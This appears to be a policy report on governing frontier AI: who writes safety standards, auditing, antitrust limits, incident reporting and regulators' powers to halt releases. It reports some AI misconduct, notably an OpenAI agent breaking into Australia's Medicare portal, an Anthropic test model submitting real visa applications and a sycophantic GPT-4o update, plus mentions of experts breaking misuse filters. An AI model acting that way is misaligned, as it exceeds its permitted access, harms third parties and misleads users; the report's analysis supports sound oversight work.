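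Few firms will train AI auditors if no company has to hire them. A legal duty that starts in a year or two gives firms a reason to prepare, but an immediate duty might attract unqualified auditors willing to sign a report. The White House accord's deadline of 31 December is four weeks after the meeting that set it. Companies can sign a contract with an auditor in that time, but AAL-2 audits take months, so the first reports under the accord are likely to be limited.

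## Who should write the safety standards?

Auditors need a standard to audit against, and under the White House accord the companies being audited will write it. Who writes the standard can affect which products reach the market. For example, a rule might set how long a filter against biological misuse must withstand attack by experts. UK AISI's experts broke one leading system in 10 minutes and another in just over seven hours. A five-hour minimum would exclude only the weaker system, while a ten-hour minimum would exclude both.

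The main candidates for writing the safety standards are a government agency, an industry body supervised by the government, an industry body on its own, and government-licensed private regulators that compete for developers' business.

### A government agency

A legislature can give an agency a general duty, such as limiting the risk of biological misuse, and let the agency write the detailed standards. In the United States, an agency usually publishes a draft rule, takes comments from companies and the public, and then issues a binding version. Companies can argue for a weaker rule but have no vote on it.

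The organisations that wrote to Senate leaders in September want the government to set the standards. Senator Sanders wants binding international rules instead of voluntary industry standards, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. Some of the industry agrees. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, said that solutions would come from the public and government in consultation with industry, according to *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026).

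The main objection to having an agency write the standards is that it knows much less than the companies do. Mark Thomas, a student at Harvard Law School, argues in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026) that the details a rule-writer needs are either trade secrets or known only to insiders. Thomas adds that rigid government pay and hiring make it hard to recruit people who could interpret those details. Another objection is that models change faster than laws.

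An agency can get round some of these problems by demanding information, as the EU AI Office now does, and by letting others draft, as the EU did with its Code of Practice. A legislature could pay for more staff by charging developers fees. Thomas replies that the EU already leaves technical standards to private bodies made up mostly of industry participants, so direct regulation ends up looking like the supervised industry body he favours. He is partly right, but an agency that writes the standards itself can set a strict rule that no company asked for, while a supervisor mostly reacts to what the industry proposes.

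### How FINRA works

Proposals for a supervised industry body usually copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that sets binding rules for its members under government oversight. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that oversees FINRA, has governed financial markets through such organisations since 1934.

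A brokerage firm must join FINRA to trade securities, so a firm that dislikes the rules cannot leave and keep trading. According to Thomas, FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's. Industry fees fund this budget, which is 130 times CAISI's annual budget.

The work of making and enforcing a rule proceeds as follows:

1. FINRA drafts the rule within limits set by the SEC. The SEC also controls the make-up of FINRA's board and currently requires a majority of directors to be independent of the industry.
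2. If the change is minor, it takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it. The public has 60 days to comment, and the SEC can reverse the change during that time.
3. If the change is major, the public comments first and the SEC must approve it. This often takes a few months.
4. FINRA inspects its members and investigates suspected breaches. It can fine a firm, make it compensate customers, suspend it or bar it permanently.
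5. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

FINRA and its predecessor have had serious failures. In the "odd-eighths" scandal of 1994, researchers found that dealers on the Nasdaq exchange were avoiding certain prices, which kept trading costs high for customers. The SEC responded by requiring more varied governing boards, with seats reserved for the public. After Bernie Madoff's investment fraud was exposed, FINRA created an office for whistleblowers. Critics still complain that FINRA is not transparent enough, that it has a conflict of interest because it spends the fines it collects, and that people under investigation lack some basic legal protections.

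Thomas reports that the SEC has compared this model with alternatives and consistently found that its expertise, flexibility and low cost outweigh the risk of capture. The SEC knows the system better than anyone, but it has a stake in the outcome, because it might have to take on much of FINRA's work itself if it decided against the model.

### Firms that regulate one another

Thomas wants Congress to create a similar system for AI. Every developer above certain thresholds, based on measures such as computing power, revenue and research spending, would have to join the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group that would operate under a new federal agency. Thomas says the group included every major developer except xAI in April 2026. The forum would deal only with catastrophic risks, such as chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, attacks on critical infrastructure, and AI that acts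 dangerously by itself.

Compulsory membership is meant to solve the problem in the two-company example, where each company gains by skipping a safeguard whatever its rival does. If both must meet the same standard and face the same penalties, neither loses business to the other by being careful.

Thomas illustrates this with a model that scores above a set level on a test of biological risk. The developer must then run further tests and submit the results to the forum before releasing the model. If the results are inadequate, the developer must add safeguards or keep the model off the market. If the developer releases it anyway, the forum can suspend the model and impose a fine. The federal agency could also have the power to sue if the forum did nothing.

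The obvious danger is capture by the member companies. FINRA has thousands of members, while an AI body might have a dozen, each with great political influence. Thomas would give every member a seat on the board, alongside independent directors whom the agency approves. With 12 companies, an independent majority would need at least 13 independent directors, for a board of at least 25.

Thomas replies that companies already shape AI policy through private lobbying, and that a formal process would at least make them argue in public. He also thinks a dozen companies would be easier to watch than 3,000. That is plausible for detecting breaches, but punishing them could be harder. FINRA can bar one broker without much effect on the market, but barring a leading AI developer would disrupt millions of customers, and the developer would know the forum was reluctant to do it.

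He is less worried that big companies will use the rules to keep out smaller ones, because training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars and compliance would add relatively little. Whether that holds depends on where Congress sets the thresholds, since a company just above them could find the same costs much harder to bear.

### The offer to the G7

The largest developers proposed their own way to share the work when their leaders joined the heads of the G7 governments at a summit in Evian, France, on 17 June 2026. According to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), the executives asked governments to share some oversight with the companies through a common framework for setting standards. Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, called for a standards body led by the United States in close cooperation with other democracies. Dario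 Amodei of Anthropic urged governments not to let their rules diverge. Gomez told Fortune (2026) that the leaders and executives largely agreed that democratic countries need to coordinate standards and regulation.

Common rules would spare companies from complying with a different set in each country. Brookings, a Washington think tank, thought the governments should accept the offer with two changes: government and civil society should take part in the process, and the resulting framework should be enforceable. It also wanted the standards to cover how companies behave in the market, including whether they give application developers access to models and computing power.

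Brookings cites the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 established in 1989 to set standards against money laundering, as a precedent. Those who ignore its standards risk being blacklisted in financial markets. But governments run the task force, and they had agreed on the need for it. In AI, the United States has not signed even the voluntary Paris call. Adding competition rules could make agreement even harder, because they would threaten the companies' business as well as address safety.

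### Hassabis's plan

In July, Hassabis published a more detailed proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He suggested that the United States establish a standards body modelled on FINRA, with federal oversight and a board that includes independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Industry would provide most of the body's funding.

The body would first decide which models count as "Frontier-class", using benchmarks that it regularly updates. Any organisation whose model reached the thresholds would become a "Frontier Lab". The body would then assess the model for dangerous skills in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and look for signs of deception or attempts to get past safeguards. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories would help with national security tests.

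At first, developers would voluntarily submit models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the assessment had proved effective and robust, frontier models would have to pass it before deployment in the American market. The rule could also apply to foreign and open-weight models, but models below the frontier would be exempt.

The 30-day limit resembles the one in President Trump's executive order, and a developer could also satisfy the voluntary stage by submitting a model the day before release. Unlike the order, the plan covers far more than cyber capabilities and has a compulsory second stage.

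Hassabis does not specify who would decide that the assessment was good enough for the second, mandatory stage to begin. If industry representatives had to agree, they could keep the system voluntary by continuing to find faults in the tests. A law could prevent this by setting the start date in advance, or by giving the decision to a federal agency.

The tests raise a similar problem, because developers would help to design the first ones and so would know what they contained. Hassabis accepts that the body should eventually create its own secret tests. He also wants to update the tests perhaps every quarter at first, which would be much faster than most legislation.

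Hassabis gave up running Google's AI work in August and is now chair of Google DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). He has continued to call for international standards.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were discussing such a body before Amodei called for coordination in his September essay. OpenAI confirmed the joint work in mid-September and said the idea came from Hassabis's proposal. But federal oversight, an essential part of that proposal, was soon missing.

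The original plan for a standards body stalled because a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The White House had told the companies to find consensus within the industry before the government became involved. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were going ahead without the order. They hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, under the provisional name Standards Authority for Frontier AI. By early December, no major news outlet appears to have reported a launch.

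Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* lists four planned tasks:

- supporting outside organisations that test models before release
- writing guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents
- defining how companies' voluntary safety commitments should work in practice
- setting qualifications for independent auditors.

The working group has not agreed on whether the authority should also test models itself. Some members want it to do so because they think CAISI lacks the resources for thorough testing.

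An industry body can start work without waiting for Congress, and common definitions would help even if they were voluntary. If each signatory of the White House accord writes its own minimum standards, outsiders will find them hard to compare. The new authority could provide a single set, though three of the six signatories, including Meta and Nvidia, are not backing it.

The weakness of this approach is enforcement. The companies have not said what powers the authority would have, and without a law it could not stop a developer from leaving. In the two-company example, a voluntary standard with no penalty leaves both companies with the same reason to skip the safeguard. Supporters can answer that expulsion would embarrass a member, and that a government could later make the standards binding. Some company representatives still hope for a relationship with the US government. The authority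 could be useful for drafting standards, but it would be a poor substitute for a body that can enforce them.

Its choice of people also shows how small the field is. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, was reportedly a possible scientific adviser. So was Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Both have relevant expertise, but the authority's rules on auditors would affect evaluators such as METR.

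### Cohere's charge of a cartel

On 13 September, Gomez accused the dominant American developers of using fear to seek control over their competitors. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he called their plan "a cartel by any other name". He agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few companies writing them while also deciding how fast the technology develops.

One of his examples is the credit-rating industry. In 1975 the SEC officially recognised three firms to rate bonds, without publishing criteria that would let others qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. The issuers of those securities had paid for the ratings. This is a good argument for open membership and against letting companies choose who evaluates them. It is weaker evidence against industry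 bodies as such, because the barrier to new firms came from a government regulator.

Cohere has an interest in the outcome. It competes with the companies Gomez criticises, and its safety framework scored lowest in SaferAI's assessment, so strict common standards might burden it more than its rivals. Yet BetaKit noted that Cohere also signed the Paris call, whose signatories agreed to develop and follow common technical standards. Gomez therefore objects to who writes the standards rather than to having any.

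Hassabis's plan answers part of the charge by exempting models below the frontier and letting anyone who meets the benchmarks become a Frontier Lab. The Standards Authority could do the same by admitting smaller developers on equal terms and publishing its drafts for comment.

### What rivals may agree

Competition law limits what rival companies can do together. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that an agreement to slow AI development could breach the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, because it can look like a deal to restrict output or innovation. Exemptions for joint research only partly protect such agreements.

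Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares cooperation on AI safety with the sharing of cybersecurity information under a 2014 government policy. Under that policy, companies can generally share technical information about threats and defences, provided they leave out commercial information such as prices, costs, output and strategic plans. The same principles could apply to AI companies working together on safety.

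| What rivals might do together | Likely risk under US competition law |
|---|---|
| Share model vulnerabilities, signs of misuse, incident reports and defensive techniques | Low, if the information is technical |
| Develop a common method for measuring how well a filter resists attack | Fairly low, if others can take part and each company makes its own product decisions |
| Agree that nobody will release a model until its filter reaches a certain score | Higher, because it affects product design and release dates |
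| Agree to slow down development | Highest, even if the reason is safety |

A single company can delay its model for as long as it likes, but the law becomes relevant when competitors agree to delay theirs.

AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning protection from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate safety work and offered to meet any developer with concerns. His department was reportedly considering new guidance.

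Independent experts mostly prefer guidance too. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a group of competition specialists and published their answers anonymously. Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted the agencies to explain what they would allow, for instance through letters responding to a specific plan. One cited a Supreme Court ruling against a society of engineers, in which the court rejected the society's argument that public safety justified its ban on competitive bidding. AI companies therefore can't assume that a good safety reason will legally justify an agreement that reduces competition.

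Guidance tells companies how the agencies intend to use their discretion, but Mondaq notes that private plaintiffs and state authorities could still sue. A statute offers more certainty. Congress has written FINRA's role into law, which allows brokerage firms to coordinate on standards of conduct without breaking competition law. A supervised AI body could have the same protection, with a government agency checking that members did not abuse it. As now planned, the Standards Authority would have neither this protection nor government supervision.

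### Competing private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that competing private regulators write the detailed rules, rather than the state or a single industry body. Under this system, which they call regulatory markets, the government sets the outcomes it wants, licenses private regulators to achieve them, and requires each developer to buy oversight from one of these regulators. Competition is meant to reward regulators that find cheaper and better methods, and private regulators can pay enough to attract specialists.

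Private regulators may compete by being lenient, as the auditors in Gujarat did. In a regulatory market, the government prevents this by checking whether each regulator achieves the required outcomes and withdrawing the licence of any that does not. Thomas objects that the government would have to duplicate the private regulators' work by running its own tests to check their results. It could reduce this duplication by repeating only a random sample of the tests, as the trial in Gujarat did. But no sample of tests can establish that a very rare disaster will not happen, so the government would often have to judge a regulator's methods as well as its results.

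In 2025 the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version called private governance. A developer that joins a government-certified private body gains protection from certain lawsuits. If one member's safety failure leads the government to withdraw the body's certification, every member loses that protection. Developers therefore have a reason to avoid lenient bodies and monitor one another.

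Whether this works depends on how much the protection is worth. Suppose, using invented numbers, that joining a lenient body saves a developer $20 million a year, but the body is 4 percentage points more likely than a strict one to lose its certification that year. If losing legal protection would cost the developer $1 billion, the extra risk costs it

0.04 × $1 billion = $40 million

a year on average, so it does better with the strict body. If the protection were worth only $300 million, the extra risk would cost $12 million and the developer would choose the lenient body.

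The size of a body matters too. If a developer has nine fellow members, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious failure in a given year, the chance of at least one failure among them is

1 − 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.086

or about 9 per cent. With only one fellow member, it is 1 per cent. Thomas points out that small, specialised bodies would therefore put less pressure on their members to behave well. Requiring a minimum number of members would help, but he thinks it would leave something close to a single supervised industry body. A large body creates another difficulty: a government may hesitate to punish it if doing so would remove legal protection from most of the industry at once.

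California's S.B. 813 began as a plan along these lines, before legislators removed the legal protection.

### One filter standard under each system

Suppose the aim is a rule that a filter must withstand ten hours of attack by experts, and a developer's filter lasts only seven.

| Author | How the ten-hour rule comes about | How it changes | What happens to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | The agency drafts it, takes comments and issues it | Usually through another round of drafting and comments | It must improve the filter or face legal penalties |
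| Supervised industry body | The body drafts it and the agency approves it | Minor changes take effect at once; major ones may take months | The body can fine it or suspend the model |
| Industry body on its own | The members agree on it, within competition law | Whenever the members agree | It may lose its membership but can still release the model |
| Competing private regulators | The state sets an outcome, and one regulator chooses ten hours as its measure | Each regulator decides for itself | It must improve the filter or find another licensed regulator with a different measure |

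Suppose researchers publish an automated attack that breaks the same filter in two hours. The ten-hour figure can stay, but the test is out of date until it includes the new attack. Thomas would count updates to testing benchmarks as minor changes, so a supervised industry body could add the attack immediately, while an agency might need months.

A body could also use the same speed to weaken the rule. If it replaced its best attackers with less skilled ones, more filters would last ten hours without any change to the published number. The supervising agency would have time to reverse the decision, but only if its staff understood the tests well enough to notice.

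## How are safeguards overseen once a system is in use?

A standard is of limited use if developers have to meet it only at release. Developers update their models, and an update can weaken a safeguard or create a new problem. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was so flattering that it endorsed users' bad ideas. OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it, but began to withdraw it three days later.

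Users also find failures that testers missed, as Amazon's researchers did with Claude Fable 5. And a model that is fairly safe as a chatbot may do serious damage once a business connects it to email and payment systems, a combination the developer may never have tested.

### Monitoring and correction

What a company can monitor depends on which records it holds. The developer sees the requests that reach its model, while the deployer sees what the product did with the answers, such as which payments it made. If they delete their logs too soon, nobody can reconstruct a failure discovered months later. The EU's Code of Practice commits its signatories to monitoring after release, while the American state laws mostly leave such monitoring to the company's own framework.

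A developer can correct a hosted model for every customer at once by adding a filter, restoring an earlier version or switching the model off, but it cannot recall weights that have been published. California's S.B. 53 requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they will respond to critical safety incidents. Unlike the EU's AI Act, it does not let authorities order a model off the market.

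Three US agencies published voluntary practices for developers in October 2026. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, these ask developers to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the AI agents did, find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting the system.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching medical spending for an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on government emails and text messages, reports that the agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without a password. It read parts of some internal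 files and created a small test file.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, rated the impact as low.

The delay caused more concern. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of training and test runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. It told the Australian government that it had spent the time between the two dates "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The email came 84 days after the breach. OpenAI took up to 55 days to notice the breach and at least 29 more to tell the agency.

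The government also lost time. Services Australia checked that inbox once a day and saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. The agency confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the breach until 19 September.

### What the reporting rules would have required

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) distinguishes rules that cover only actual harm from rules that also cover events that could have caused harm. Most official definitions, including the EU's, cover only actual harm. The table compares the main rules for frontier model developers.

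| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days after the developer learns of its model's involvement | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No general duty to publish reports |
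| California's S.B. 53 | Injury or death from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model's deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in urgent cases | An anonymised annual summary, from January 2027 |
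| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same definition as California's | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | An annual report by the office |

Illinois's S.B. 315 closely resembles the other two state laws, apart from its compulsory audits.

None of these rules would clearly have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach.

| Rule | Did the breach qualify? | Deadline if it had, counting from 12 August |
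|---|---|---|
| EU | Probably not. The impact was low and in Australia, and the Act may not cover internal tests. | 17 August, if it was a serious cybersecurity breach under the code |
| California | Almost certainly not. Nobody was hurt, and the agent is not known to have deceived OpenAI. | 27 August |
| New York | No, because the law was not in force. The definition would also have excluded it. | 15 August |

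The result in Illinois would probably have been the same as in California, if Illinois defines an incident similarly. From 2028, auditors there might at least find incidents that a company should have reported.

A shorter deadline alone would therefore have made no difference. The deadlines also start only when the developer discovers the incident, so shortening the first 55 days would have required better monitoring.

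Another weakness is that none of these rules clearly requires a developer to tell the organisation its agent has broken into. In this case, Services Australia needed the information most, because it could close the security hole. S.B. 53, as published on the legal database Counsel Stack, allows California to pass reports to its legislature and governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments.

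Australia had little law of its own to rely on. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 45 Australian provisions on general-purpose AI, only two of which dealt with reporting serious incidents. The government is reviewing its procedures and intends to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

A better rule would cover any significant unauthorised access to someone else's system, whether or not it caused injury, and would require the developer to tell the system's owner. The EU's data protection law already gives organisations 72 hours to report a breach of personal data to the authorities. With the same limit, counted from 12 August, Services Australia would have received the warning 26 days earlier. The rule would also need a threshold to exclude minor events, since developers carry out billions of runs and could overwhelm a small agency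 with reports.

### New American reporting duties

The US government changed its approach in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a real State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but it had failed to load. None of the applications went through.

The White House's AI task force then told all developers to report incidents immediately and fix the damage. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the task force called this a national security obligation but named no penalties. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported on 12 November that officials were still developing national standards for the reports. Until those standards exist, companies have to guess what counts as an incident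 and how quickly they must report it.

The October practices might have covered the Medicare breach, because their definition of a control incident doesn't require harm to anyone outside the company. But OpenAI could argue that the agent got past the portal's controls rather than limits OpenAI had set for it. The practices also cover near misses, which are events that create a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Developers can report both control incidents and near misses to NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Such a system should collect events like the warnings OpenAI's staff noticed before the Hugging Face break-in.

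Developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also have an agreement to share information with one another on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). As of November 2025, it was unclear how much they used the agreement.

### Candour and publicity

A good incident report records what failed, when staff found out and what they knew at the time. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. A company may therefore write as little as possible, or spend weeks having lawyers check each sentence.

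S.B. 53 reduces this risk by exempting incident reports from California's public records law. According to Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026), the White House task force wants agencies to allow at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility for companies that are victims of AI-driven cyberattacks and voluntarily report incidents and vulnerabilities in good faith. This could help a hospital attacked by an AI agent, for example.

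If governments extend such protection to developers, they should keep it narrow. A law could stop a regulator from using the report as evidence but still let the regulator punish the underlying failure. The law should not protect a company that reports late without good reason.

Public disclosure needs separate rules, because announcing a flaw before anyone has fixed it helps attackers. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models, along with six cases, which did not include the Medicare breach. According to the Tom's Hardware article *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, cases affecting other organisations go on a "Slow Track", though OpenAI aims to publish an initial notice as soon as possible.

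Services Australia also wanted to delay publication. On 18 September its head of cybersecurity planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. The portal had been offline for three days by then, so the case for secrecy was weaker than when it was open to attack. The public learned of the breach when the prime minister announced it later that month.

### Protection for whistleblowers

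An employee may know about a failure that managers prefer not to report. S.B. 53 forbids developers from punishing certain staff who warn the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a breach of the act or a substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to the person who used it.

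The protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor or an engineer from another team who came across an unreported break-in would have to rely on other laws. An employee who reported the Medicare breach would probably not have been protected either, because the breach did not pose a catastrophic risk.

Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower law has protected people, including contractors and former staff, who report breaches of the AI Act. This protection is broader than California's, but it may not help someone who works in San Francisco much.

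Reports can also come from outside the company. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes users and victims among the people a reporting system can serve, and S.B. 53 requires California to accept incident reports from the public. Outsiders can describe the harm they saw but can rarely tell which safeguard failed.

### Chatbots and sexual images

Regulators have gone further with consumer products, where harm is often easier to see. Since January 2026, California's S.B. 243 has required companies that run companion chatbots, which act as friends or romantic partners, to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. The procedure must include referring those users to crisis services.

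If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for that user. Unlike S.B. 53, this law lets anyone injured by a violation sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

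The weak point is the word "knows". A company that never checks ages may avoid some of the duties that protect children.

American federal law on sexual images made without consent focuses on removing them. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish such images, including realistic ones made by AI. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. Removal can limit how far an image spreads, but the act does not require developers of image models to prevent such images from being made.

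Regulators can also press a developer to change its safeguards once a system is in use. In January 2026, people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised images of real women and children on the social network X. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Within days, X said it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Public anger and threats from other governments probably contributed too.

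### Australia's industry codes

Australia uses co-regulation for harmful online content. Under its Online Safety Act 2021, the process works as follows:

1. Industry associations draft a code for their part of the internet, such as search engines or social media, and consult the public.
2. The eSafety Commissioner, an independent regulator, registers the code if it provides appropriate safeguards for the community.
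3. If the code falls short, the commissioner can write a binding standard to replace it.
4. The commissioner can order a company to comply with a registered code, even if the company had no part in drafting it. Ignoring the order can lead to a penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

The commissioner's power to replace a code gives the industry a reason to draft a good one. In 2023 she declined to register a search engine code because it did not deal with generative AI. The industry revised the code, and she registered it that September. She rejected two other codes and wrote standards instead, which took effect in December 2024. One covers AI services that could generate child abuse material, as well as websites that distribute AI models.

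A later set of codes deals with content unsuitable for children. Since March 2026, companies whose AI chatbots can have sexual conversations or encourage self-harm have had to check users' ages and keep children away from this content. A company cannot avoid these duties by not asking users' ages, as it can under California's law.

The commissioner has also acted against particular companies. In October 2025 she sent legal notices to four companion chatbot providers, including Character.AI, requiring them to explain how they protected children. After she warned another company that it was breaking the rules, it stopped offering in Australia its "nudify" services, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes.

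Companies write the standards under both Australia's model and the White House accord, but Australia's has an important advantage because a public authority can replace a weak code. But the process is slow. The commissioner asked for the later codes in July 2024, and the rules for chatbots took effect 20 months later. And because the codes deal with content, they would not have prevented an agent from breaking into the Medicare portal.

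### Enforcing promises through consumer law

Consumer law can make a company's public promises about safety enforceable even without a law on AI. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove deception, it must show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices, but it does not have to show that the company meant to mislead them.

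If a developer advertises that it monitors everything its agents do, but its logs show that it monitored only 90 per cent of sessions, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive even if no agent had caused harm. Consumer law does little about vaguer promises such as "we take safety seriously", which the FTC would struggle to treat as deceptive.

State governments have similar powers. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts, alleging that it had misled people about ChatGPT's safety and put children at risk. The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports that the states want penalties, damages and changes to the product. They also want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show that they are aligned with human values. A court may be reluctant to order this under consumer law, since it goes far beyond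 correcting an advertisement.

The FTC opened its own inquiry in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI document demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the demands cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The FTC can use the marketing materials and internal records to compare what the companies told customers with what they did.

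On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). People at other AI companies received similar demands. The inquiry also includes METR, which AI developers have used to investigate incidents. Outside evaluators may become more careful about what they write down if they expect the government to ask for it.

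By 4 November, the FTC had announced no legal action against Anthropic or OpenAI. If it finds that either company deceived customers, it will probably first seek an order governing that company's future conduct. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first case of deception, but it can seek large penalties if the company later breaks the order.

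## Should a regulator be able to stop a release?

Consumer law mostly deals with products already on sale, but a regulator with the power to stop a release could act before a dangerous model reached the public. Congress has never passed a law giving an agency this power over AI models, although the Commerce Department achieved much the same effect in June 2026, when it used export controls to force Claude Fable 5 off the market. Politicians and companies have since proposed several laws that would create such a power. The proposals differ mainly in who has to prove what and what happens if the regulator is slow.

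### Six powers, from weakest to strongest

| Power | Who must show what | If the regulator is late |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information | The regulator gives a legal reason for asking | The company can release the model |
| Order corrections | The regulator shows a breach or a serious risk | The model stays on sale unchanged |
| Impose a fine | The regulator proves a breach | The harm may already have happened |
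| Ask a court for a halt | The regulator persuades a judge | The company can release the model until the judge rules |
| Order a halt | The regulator makes the finding that the law requires, and the company must go to court to undo the order | The company can release the model until the order arrives |
| Require approval first | The developer shows that the model meets the standard | The model stays off the market, unless the law sets a deadline |

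The European Commission has most of these powers, but developers do not need its approval before a release.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose experts got past a model's filter once in twenty attempts, and nobody knows whether criminals would do as well. With this evidence, a regulator probably couldn't prove the model dangerous, and the developer probably couldn't prove it safe. The developer could therefore release the model if the regulator had the burden of proof, but not if the developer had it.

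If the regulator has to act to stop a model, every week of delay helps the developer. If the developer needs approval first, officials have less reason to hurry. They will get the blame if they approve a model that causes a disaster, but if they hold back a safe one for six months, the people it would have helped may never find out.

A law can deal with this by requiring approval but allowing the release if the regulator misses a deadline. Developers would then have a reason to answer the regulator's questions slowly, so the law should also pause the deadline while the regulator waits for information.

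### What the American proposals would allow

OpenAI's June 2026 proposal would make evaluation compulsory but would not give the government a veto over a model's release.

Anthropic has privately shared a draft bill with members of Congress. According to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could stop a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Outside evaluators would review each developer regularly and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of this kind.

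In an essay of 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed independent safety tests, with government authority to block models that officials consider unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

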